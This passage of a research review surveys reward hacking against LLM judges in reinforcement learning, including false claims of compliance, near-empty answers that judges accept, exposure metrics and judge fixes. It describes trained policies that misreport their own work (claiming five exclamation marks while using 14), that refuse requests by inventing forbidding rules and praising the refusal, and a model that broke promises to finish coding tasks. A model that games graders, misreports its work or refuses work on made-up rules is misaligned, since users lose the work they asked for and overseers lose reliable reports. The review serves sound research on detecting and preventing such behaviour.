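Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group had found the same behaviour a few months earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, they describe examining responses with suspiciously high rewards from their first training runs and writing a separate rubric to penalise the patterns they found. The rubric sets the reward to zero if a response contains praise of the user's question or of the response itself, such as a closing note that calls the answer well structured and comprehensive. They report that training became markedly more stable and could run for longer, but they too give no rates.

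### What the two examples show

The example for the fine-tuned judge is a request for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party that, among many other requirements, allows only five exclamation marks. The policy trained against the original judge wrote an invitation with 14, then stated that it had used five. It then wrote out the invitation three more times and began a fifth version, saying in headings that it had revised the text to meet the limit.

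This is a false statement about one criterion rather than general self-praise, so the Ant Group rubric, which looks for words of praise, would probably miss it. A judge that doesn't do its own count may take the statement as evidence that the criterion was met.

The policy trained against the fine-tuned judge wrote a single invitation with no commentary. The invitation looks much better, but it has ten exclamation marks, twice the limit, and its first paragraph has 34 words, although the prompt asked for around 50.

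In a similar example for the added criteria, a teacher wants five jokes about numbers, about half of which should mention fruit or vegetables. Without the added criteria, the policy wrote that its jokes met the requirements, added a note after each one listing the requirements it satisfied, and then repeated the whole set. It also wrote that about half the jokes involved fruit or vegetables, when four of the five did. With the added criteria, the policy wrote five jokes without notes, but all five mentioned fruit or vegetables.

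Two prompts are too few to show how often this happens, but in both, the remedy removed the claim and the response still broke an instruction. If fewer responses claimed compliance, that would therefore be weak evidence that they followed instructions better.

### Measured cases

The clearest numbers come from *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later project at New York University and Meta. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the training judge. They first fine-tuned the models on answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then ran reinforcement learning with a reward that gave partial credit for each criterion.

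After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the responses for mentioning the rubric or asserting their own correctness, structure or length. One prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The published excerpt of one response describes a derivation without giving one, then claims that the answer is at least 7,000 words long and meets the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response full marks. Another policy's response to the same prompt contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

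The researchers had the same judge regrade the 3,082 flagged responses out of 4,096, telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The average score across all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422, and then to 0.404 when the researchers removed credit for missing or empty quotations. The total drop was about 0.57 per regraded response.

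Some of the drop may have come from the new instructions being stricter in general. Regrading honest responses with the same instructions would help test this, but the unflagged responses kept their old scores. The comparison policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but it could not have changed much because only 1.7% of its responses were flagged. In the main results, a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, had similar instructions to ignore bare claims. It gave policies trained with the same general recipe scores of 0.682 and 0.815 on held-out science questions. The size of the drop may therefore depend on the judge and the stage of training.

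The comparison policy had instead learned by writing its own responses and matching the larger model's probabilities for each next token, so it never copied finished answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the finished answers contained claims of compliance because the larger model had instructions to maximise its rubric score. It was also instructed not to mention the rubric. Fine-tuning on those answers would then have taught the other policy to make such claims, and reinforcement learning would have made them more common.

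In a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score, the policy learned a different shortcut that the judge also rewarded. It wrote outlines that tell the reader what to discuss without discussing it. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of responses as outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

A judge this lenient also weakens the training signal. At step 600 of the first run, all eight responses to a prompt received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, the rubric scores provided no basis for favoring any response over the others.

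Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several judges and counted claims of compliance in its responses on IFEval, where programs independently check whether instructions were followed. After training with Rubric-ARM-8B, 133 of the 541 responses ended in a summary or self-assessment and 56 explicitly claimed compliance, compared with 10 and 1 before training. With the other judges, at most 23 responses ended that way and at most 2 claimed compliance.

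The Rubric-ARM policy passed IFEval's strict check on 63.4% of prompts, down from 72.1%, while its loose score rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.4%. The loose check also tries each response without its last line, so many of the closing remarks probably broke an instruction themselves, for example by pushing the response over a word limit or by coming after the phrase that was supposed to end it.

### What happens when a judge reliably rewards self-praise

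In these runs it is hard to separate the effect of self-praise from everything else the judge got wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated it by adding the bias themselves. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following prompts with the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\, b$$

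where *J*_unbiased is an ordinary judge's score and *b* is 1 if a second judge detects self-praise and 0 if not. Since they recorded both terms, they could see when the policy started to collect the bonus at the expense of the task.

Self-praise took hold after 478 steps, compared with 116 for a bonus for particular words. The researchers attribute the delay to the first 60 steps, when the odds that a successful response contained self-praise were about half the odds for an unsuccessful one. Ordinary training therefore discouraged self-praise at first. The model could already praise itself, and did so in 95% of trials when asked to.

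The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7% on IFBench, compared with 31.7% for the model before training and 33.3% for a policy trained without the bonus. The other two biases tested in that experiment lowered the score less, to 27.3% each. In a parallel experiment on health questions, the HealthBench score was 36.1 with the self-praise bonus and 47.4 without it.

The experiment is little evidence of how often the problem arises, because real judges don't add a fixed bonus for self-praise, and half a point is a large bonus. But it shows that a policy can train for hundreds of steps before it starts exploiting a weakness, so a check early in training could miss the problem.

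### Telling the judge to ignore claims

The regrading in *OPD Before RL* suggests an easy defence, which is to tell the judge from the start that claims are not evidence. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tested a similar instruction on language models that approve or deny customers' requests. After a denial, a customer could send a follow-up with an unverified claim. Telling the models to treat everything the customer wrote as unverified reduced approvals of these follow-ups to 5.2% or less for three models, but only partly corrected a fourth. The instruction was less effective when the conversation contained a scripted reply promising to consider more information. One of the three models then still approved up to 45.3% of the follow-ups. The instruction did not make the models deny requests that clearly deserved approval.

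A customer's message is only loosely comparable to a response being graded, but the result suggests that such an instruction helps with some judges and can't be relied on with all of them.

Even a judge that ignored every explicit claim of compliance could give credit for missing content. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion during medical training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place whether or not they claimed compliance. GPT-4o-mini still marked the criterion as met in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The edits may have left traces of the required content, but the gap between the two conditions was only 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini.

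A program can check some criteria without relying on the response's claims. Liu and Wang's judge can write and run short programs. They gave it a prompt that requires at least 15 uses of the letter p, along with one response that has 16 and another that has 13. It counted correctly and preferred the response with 16 in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge, which can only read, preferred the one with 13 every time.

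### Why claims worked here and not on AlpacaEval

Fixed persuasive texts, including one that simply claimed compliance, won under 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. No experiment has isolated why similar claims succeed in training, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

The training judges may have been weaker. He and colleagues found that the original Maverick judge was easier to exploit than the fine-tuned one, and in the deletion test the newer GPT-5.4-mini withdrew credit more often than GPT-4o-mini. But nobody has compared Maverick or Qwen3-32B with AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo judge on the same claims. Fine-tuning on human verdicts may also have changed how the Maverick judge handles such responses in particular, apart from making it better in general.

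Grading by criteria may also help these claims succeed, because a rubric judge is usually given only one response, and a claim of compliance supplies answers to the rubric's questions. Rubric-ARM complicates this explanation because its judge compares two responses, and the policy trained against it still learned to claim compliance. Comparison may be less of a safeguard when both responses are serious attempts.

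A third possibility is that a claim works best when it accompanies an attempt at the task. The claim in the null model's text had to make up for a complete failure, while the one in the dragon example had to make up only for a wrong number of exclamation marks. The Boltzmann response shows that the attempt can be minimal, although it did at least use the right vocabulary.

Training also tries out many wordings and reinforces those that its particular judge rewards, whereas the persuasive texts for AlpacaEval were fixed in advance. It can exploit weaker effects too. A text that changes only a few verdicts in a hundred is useless for topping a leaderboard, but it can spread to most responses over hundreds of training steps.

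A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the first three explanations. It would add the same claim to responses that narrowly fail, responses that fail badly and irrelevant text, then have several judges grade each version both against a rubric and in comparison with another answer. None of these studies measured the share of verdicts that changed from fail to pass, which would show how much each factor contributes.

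## Near-empty answers marked correct, and which of them training finds

The policies in the previous section mostly claimed compliance in responses that made some attempt at the task, and their judges had no single right answer to compare with. Judges have also accepted responses that contain no answer to questions with a known answer, which should be easier to grade. In some training runs, the policy ended up writing almost nothing but such responses.

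### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 30,000 questions. The training judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model from the same family. It read the question, the smaller model's response and the reference answer, then output yes for a reward of 1 or no for a reward of 0.

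During training the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers later ran the policy on 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only the same short heading, of the kind that normally introduces an explanation. Twelve similar openings made up another 5%. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

A program that compares final answers would have rejected a bare heading, but such programs also reject many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on maths. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, for example because a response gave an angle in degrees and the reference gave it in radians. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Developers therefore use a judge even when they know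 the answer, either alone or to recheck the answers a program rejects.

### How often judges accept near-empty answers

To see how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues had judges grade ten fixed responses, using each one as the response to every question in five test sets. Four of the responses are a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six are openings or headings, three in English and three translations of one of the English ones. Two of the test sets have general questions, and three have maths problems: GSM8K has school arithmetic, MATH is harder, and AIME comes from a competition for strong students.

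None of the ten responses answers anything, so every "yes" is a false positive. All the general-purpose judges had the same prompt, which told them to answer "no" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The table shows false-positive rates in per cent, averaged over the ten responses. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one test set.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Worst case |
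|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

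The stronger commercial models accepted near-empty answers much less often than the large open-weight ones, but their rates depended heavily on the questions. Claude 4 accepted under 1% of the near-empty answers to multi-subject questions and over a quarter of those to AIME problems. GPT-o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, accepted almost none on AIME but 17.6% on the much easier GSM8K. Rates also depended on the exact response, and on MATH, Claude 4's ranged from 1.8% for one of the translated headings to 57.7% for a blank.

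This did not show up in ordinary agreement figures. Five of the researchers graded 500 real attempts at these questions by hand and compared their verdicts with the judges' using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.90, although Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many near-empty answers.

Blocking the ten known responses would not solve the problem, because similar phrases can also fool a grader. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short phrases for ones close in meaning to the three English openings and tried six of them on GPT-4o. The average false-positive rate for these six ranged from 5.4% on AIME to 26.3% on GSM8K, though nobody had optimised them.

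### Judge size, reasoning and the question

Larger judges often accepted more near-empty answers, but the rate did not rise steadily with size. Zhao and colleagues compared seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest near-empty answers, but its kappa with human graders was only 0.10, meaning that its grades agreed with theirs little more than chance would predict. Acceptance rates were high at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

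The researchers suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the question itself and then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. Such a judge would mark the response correct whenever it could solve the problem. They have occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. If they are right, removing the question from the prompt should help, because the judge would have nothing to solve.

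Removing the question did help, especially in maths. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME. On the multi-subject questions it fell from 51.4% to 4.9%. But on NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question can't be the whole explanation.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B, with a prompt that left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. The model accepted only 1.2% of their misleading responses on average. Most of their 13 kinds of response differ from the ten above, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a judge's false-positive rate depends as much on its prompt as on the model.

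Removing the question is practical only when the reference answer makes sense without it. In instruction following, the request contains the instructions, so the judge needs either the request or a rubric that restates them.

Zhao and colleagues also tried asking four judges to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts. The results were mixed:

- **Qwen2.5-7B** got much worse. Its average rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, and its rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.
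- **Qwen2.5-72B** improved from 66.8% to 50.9% overall but got worse on GSM8K, where it accepted 95.5%.
- **Llama-3 8B** improved on every test set. On AIME its rate fell from 82.0% to about 8%.
- **Llama-3 70B** improved on four test sets and got worse on GSM8K.

When they used reasoning and voting, all four judges accepted more near-empty answers on GSM8K than on MATH, and more on MATH than on AIME. These three maths sets get harder in that order, which fits the idea that judges solve the problem and then approve their own solution.

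The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so it can't show what each contributed. But voting can only remove random mistakes, so it helps only when the judge is usually right. If a judge accepts a bad response 80% of the time, the majority of five independent votes accepts it 94% of the time.

### Training a judge to reject openings

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on many response openings labelled as failures. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically states what has to be found and gives no answer, and checked that none of the ten test responses was among these sentences. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the original 160,000 examples and the 20,000 new ones.

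One repaired judge accepted an average of 0.1% of the near-empty answers, and 2.9% in the worst case. The other accepted an average of 0.8%, and 5.4% in the worst case. Both did ordinary grading as well as before, and the smaller one's agreement with the human graders (kappa) was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

The 20,000 added sentences account for only part of the improvement. Another team had already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the original 160,000 examples, and that judge's average rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the unmodified model under a different prompt. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training on verdicts, or from the prompt. Adding the sentences lowered the average from 1.1% to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%.

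*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out a more serious gap in the evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judges only on fixed responses and never trained a policy against them. A policy can keep trying new responses until one fools the judge. In a later study that the survey describes, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Fine-tuning the judge on strings that had fooled it prevented such collapses, but a new search found other strings that the improved judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

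### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Fine-tuning a judge on verdicts can also backfire. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, using a program to check its answers and a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to grade those the program rejected. They tried both an unmodified judge and one they had fine-tuned to grade better. The fine-tuned judge recognised 62% of the correct answers that the program had missed, compared with 49% for the unmodified judge, and its acceptances were also more often right.

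After about 450 steps of training with the fine-tuned judge, the training reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's independent scores for the same policy fell. The policy had started to write single characters or long stretches of gibberish, though nobody had shown it such responses. This did not happen with the unmodified judge, even though that judge accepted a lone symbol in 23.6% of cases when the researchers tested it directly, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned one. The researchers suggest that the policy was not capable enough to find the unmodified judge's weaknesses.

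A third judge, xVerify-3B, remained reliable both in the direct tests and in training, where its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang, Zeng and colleagues think it helps that xVerify outputs a verdict without any reasoning, because there is no chain of reasoning for a misleading response to influence. Omitting the reasoning can't be enough, though, since Llama-3 70B also output only yes or no in Zhao and colleagues' main test and accepted 80.6% of the near-empty answers. xVerify was also trained on labelled verdicts, as were the judges that Zhao and colleagues repaired.

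### Exposure

A false-positive rate describes the judge alone, but a response can only spread if the policy writes it in the first place. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two in a quantity they call exposure. For a pattern *f*, meaning one kind of misleading response, it is

$$\text{exposure}_f = N \times p_f \times \text{FPR}_f$$

where *N* is the number of responses in a training step, *p* is the share of the policy's responses that fit the pattern before training, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. The result is the number of times per step that the pattern can be expected to earn a reward.

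Suppose a training step has 256 responses. The policy writes pattern A in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, which gives 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewarded responses per step. The policy writes pattern B in 1% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, which gives 2.3. Pattern A should become common first, even though a test of the judge would show a higher error rate on pattern B.

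Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang, Zeng and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The patterns include lone symbols, gibberish, false system notices and near-empty openings. Some are claims that the answer is correct, with no answer given, and closely resemble the claims of compliance in instruction following.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on maths problems with whole-number answers. Without intervention, only 19 of its 174,760 responses fitted any of the patterns, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded a pattern only about 0.03 times per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of them replaced with misleading responses. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers made three versions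 of the policy and gave each pattern a different share in each version. This changed the pattern's frequency while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

There were 36 main runs with seven judges:

- **24 core runs** combined four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the policy.
- **9 runs** used three further judges on hard problems, to test whether the results carried over.
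- **3 control runs** used policies fine-tuned without any planted patterns.

Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 problems per step. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A program that played no part in training checked which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted responses of that kind rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

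### Which pattern came first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6, and in 5 it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. When its exposure was twice as high, it took hold in roughly half the time.

The researchers then ran two smaller sets of experiments, recording their predictions beforehand. In six runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In four others, they used a rule to reject one pattern from an earlier run, imitating a developer patching a known weakness. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first pattern.

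| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two planted patterns (6) | One pattern blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Frequency alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns exaggerate how badly the simpler measures do, because Lyu and colleagues chose those runs so that the measures would disagree. The false-positive rate alone was also quite good at the slightly different task of distinguishing patterns that would take hold from those that would not. When a pattern that took hold in the core runs was paired with one that did not, the false-positive rate was higher for the first in 93.7% of pairs, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

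In two of the six runs, both planted patterns were claims of correctness that gave no answer. The first was that the answer is correct after careful analysis, and the second was that theorems prove it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted the first on 61% of problems and the second on 90%, even though its prompt contained the correct answer. The first claim was more common in the policy's responses, at about 2.1% compared with about 0.5% for the second, and it took hold sooner in both runs, after 60 and 50 steps.

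In one of these runs, the claim with the higher false-positive rate took hold 20 steps after the other and had replaced it by the end. GRPO rewards a response only for doing better than the rest of its group. Once most responses in the group consist of a claim that the judge accepts 61% of the time, a claim that it accepts 90% of the time has an advantage, provided that the policy still writes it. In the other run, the policy had stopped writing the higher-rate claim by then. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern a policy will exploit first, but a developer who lets training continue could find a different one at the end.

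Patching had little effect. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally appeared first, another pattern took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

Exposure also helps explain why Huang, Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was easier to exploit than the unmodified one. Lyu and colleagues used both judges in their core runs. The fine-tuned judge accepted one symbol on 63% of problems, and the unmodified judge accepted it on 13%. The difference was much smaller in the earlier test, which averaged over various symbols, but a policy needs to find only one string that works well. On hard problems, all three runs with the fine-tuned judge led to exploitation, compared with one of three with the unmodified judge.

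### Errors that a policy can and can't use

A grader's mistakes do much less damage when the policy can't cause them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the grader accepted any response that contained a certain word. Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a normal grader. When the word worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it. The damage in that study depended on the product of how common the word initially was and how much advantage it gave, which is close to Lyu and colleagues' result.

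It also matters whether the same wrong answer works on many questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this with 64 prompts and a grader that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. It varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the false-positive rate fixed. The more prompts shared the answer, the more the policy exploited it, at every learning rate for which training was stable. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so it comes from what the model learns on one prompt carrying over to others. A heading or a claim of correctness is an extreme case of a shared wrong answer because it fits any question.

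### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the original model had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts and each easy problem in five to seven. During training, the model exploited planted patterns in 12 of the 21 runs that combined them with hard problems, and in none of the 12 runs with easy problems. A pattern's exposure reached 9.4 in the easy runs, well above the 1.92 that was enough for exploitation on hard problems.

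The judges were no more lenient on hard problems. Early in training they accepted 14.7% of the misleading responses in both groups. What differed was how much each acceptance was worth. With eight responses per group and rewards of 0 or 1, the advantage of an accepted response under GRPO is

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

where *q* is the share of the group that the judge accepts. (The 7 and 8 come from using the sample standard deviation.) In the first ten steps, the three judges that were easiest to fool accepted 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems, which gives an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted misleading response was therefore worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem.

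Because rejections count too, a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. A pattern that passes 61% of the time does much better than an honest attempt at a problem where 21% of responses pass, but slightly worse than one where 64% pass. When the researchers adjusted exposure for this, it ranked the exploited patterns even better in the core runs, mainly because the adjustment lowered the scores of patterns on easy problems.

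The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But the arithmetic applies to any task where honest responses rarely pass, which can include instruction-following tasks that use long rubrics with all-or-nothing grading.

### Judges and policies without exploitation

Some judges accepted almost none of the strings in Lyu and colleagues' tests. The small xVerify-0.5B accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no training run that used it led to exploitation. Qwen3.6-35B, a much larger model from 2026, was nearly as strict with 13 of them but accepted the other, a single symbol, on 84.7% of problems. A low average over all 14 would have hidden this weakness. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted one string on 1.5% of problems, one on 0.4% and the other 12 never. The researchers did not train against it because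 even the best pattern would have earned less than one reward every five steps.

The three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation either, but this is reassuring only for small models and short runs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues' larger policy learned its own way to fool the judge after about 450 steps, and Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed without any planting. Lyu and colleagues' results show which available patterns a policy will exploit first, but they provide little evidence of how often a policy will develop one without planting.

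Most of this evidence comes from maths and other questions with known answers, and Lyu and colleagues trained only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody has calculated exposure for claims of compliance under a rubric. One part of exposure, the frequency in ordinary responses, may be higher for these claims. Liu and Wang found such a claim in 1 of 541 ordinary responses to instruction-following prompts, about 17 times the frequency of all 14 maths patterns together. This comparison is weak because it rests on a single response and the models were different.

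A pattern can spread in this way even if the model has no idea what the judge rewards, but reinforcement learning can also make a model more responsive to its beliefs about graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, using invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and users or developers wanted the opposite. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader supposedly rewarded. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke a promise in order to finish a coding task 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty.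 For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

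## A small model trained to win over a reasoning judge

The judges in the previous section graded answers to questions with known answers, so a program could detect their mistakes. Essays and advice have no known answer, so researchers usually check a training judge for these tasks against a stronger judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) used this method to test whether judges that reason in writing before they score are safer to train against. The stronger judge's scores suggested that they were, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that one policy had learned to fool both judges.

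### Design

Judges are hard to compare fairly because their developers trained them on different data with different ideas of quality. Liu and colleagues therefore made one model the gold standard: gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The experiment had three stages:

1. **Labelling.** gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The prompts and responses came from Tulu 3, a public training collection.
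2. **Training the judges.** The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. Reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well. They then trained with GRPO on the reward below.
3. **Training the policies.** Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B answered other prompts from the collection, and GRPO rewarded them with a small judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b then graded them on 1,000 held-out prompts.

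The reward for a reasoning judge in the second stage was

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where *s* is gpt-oss-120b's score and *ŝ* is the small judge's. An invalid score earned −1.

This design uses gpt-oss-120b's judgments in place of human opinion, and no person graded the policies' responses. The judges' prompts already included a defence against judge-targeted output, because policies had produced it in a preliminary experiment. The prompts marked where the response began and ended, and included an instruction to treat any response crafted to get a high score as very poor.

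### Scores from the gold standard

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores rose for a while and then fell. With larger training judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. With that judge, the researchers also tried four strengths of a penalty for drifting from the original model, and none prevented the fall.

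With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training scores also approached the maximum, but gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the policies' gold-standard scores eventually fell, though less than those of policies trained on the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

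The experiment looked like a success for reasoning judges from these curves alone. The only oddity was the late acceleration, which suggested that the policies had learned something new.

### What the Llama policy had learned

The researchers read over 100 responses from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. In the published example, the user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about which habits to change to succeed.

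gpt-oss-120b gave this response a 9. Its written reasoning treats the invented rule as real and concludes that refusing was correct. It also states that the response contains no adversarial content, so the judge did make the check that its prompt asked for, and got it wrong.

The self-praise resembles that of the policies that claimed to have followed every instruction, but the invented rule works differently. A bare claim of compliance works only if the judge rates a bad answer as good. If the judge accepts the invented rule, a refusal is the right answer, and the judge can apply its standards properly to a task that the user never set. gpt-oss-120b may be particularly vulnerable to this because OpenAI trained it to give some instructions priority over others, though nobody has tested that explanation. The training should help it resist commands hidden in a response, but it could also make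 a refusal that cites a policy look proper.

Liu and colleagues then tried to fix the judge's prompt. They changed its format, content and structure, added rules aimed at this strategy, and put rules in the system prompt, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the strategy. The paper gives no scores for these attempts, so some may have helped a little.

### Arena-Hard-V2

The researchers next tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that succeeded Arena-Hard-Auto. It has 500 hard prompts, such as software engineering and maths problems, and 250 creative writing requests. The reference models are o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The main score includes style control, the benchmark's correction for length and formatting.

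They also entered a second Llama-3.1-8B policy, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compares two responses instead of scoring one. Each response's reward was the share of other responses in its GRPO group that it beat. This training took about six times as long because the judge had to compare every pair of responses in a group.

The table gives win rates against the reference models in per cent.

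| Model | Creative writing | Creative writing, no style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on comparisons | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on single scores | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

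The policy trained on comparisons scored about the same as o3, with overlapping confidence intervals on both sets. The table has no entry for Llama-3.1-8B before training, but the last row is a tuned model from the same family with nearly nine times as many parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model that answered without tricking the judge would probably score even lower.

Style control took 8 points off this policy's creative writing score and 11 off its score on hard prompts. Without the correction, it beat every other model on both sets by a wide margin. Long, heavily formatted responses evidently gave it some of its advantage, but most came from something the correction doesn't measure.

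The policy trained on single scores did much worse on hard prompts than the one trained on comparisons, although its 39.1% is still above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 27.4%. The most likely reason it did worse is that Arena-Hard-V2 uses comparisons, so the other policy had trained in the benchmark's format.

One of that policy's responses shows how this can help. The user had asked for a Python script that takes screenshots from a video every ten seconds. The response included a script that calls a function missing from the video library it uses. It also invented strict formatting requirements, presented them as the user's, met them, and repeatedly described itself as correct. GPT-4.1 treated the requirements as genuine and marked o3-mini's script down for ignoring them. In a comparison, an invented requirement thus helps the response that meets it and also hurts the competing response, which was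 written without it.

As in the first Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer to this hard prompt before comparing the two responses. But its input already included the response, and its own answer also followed the invented requirements.

### Transfer between judges

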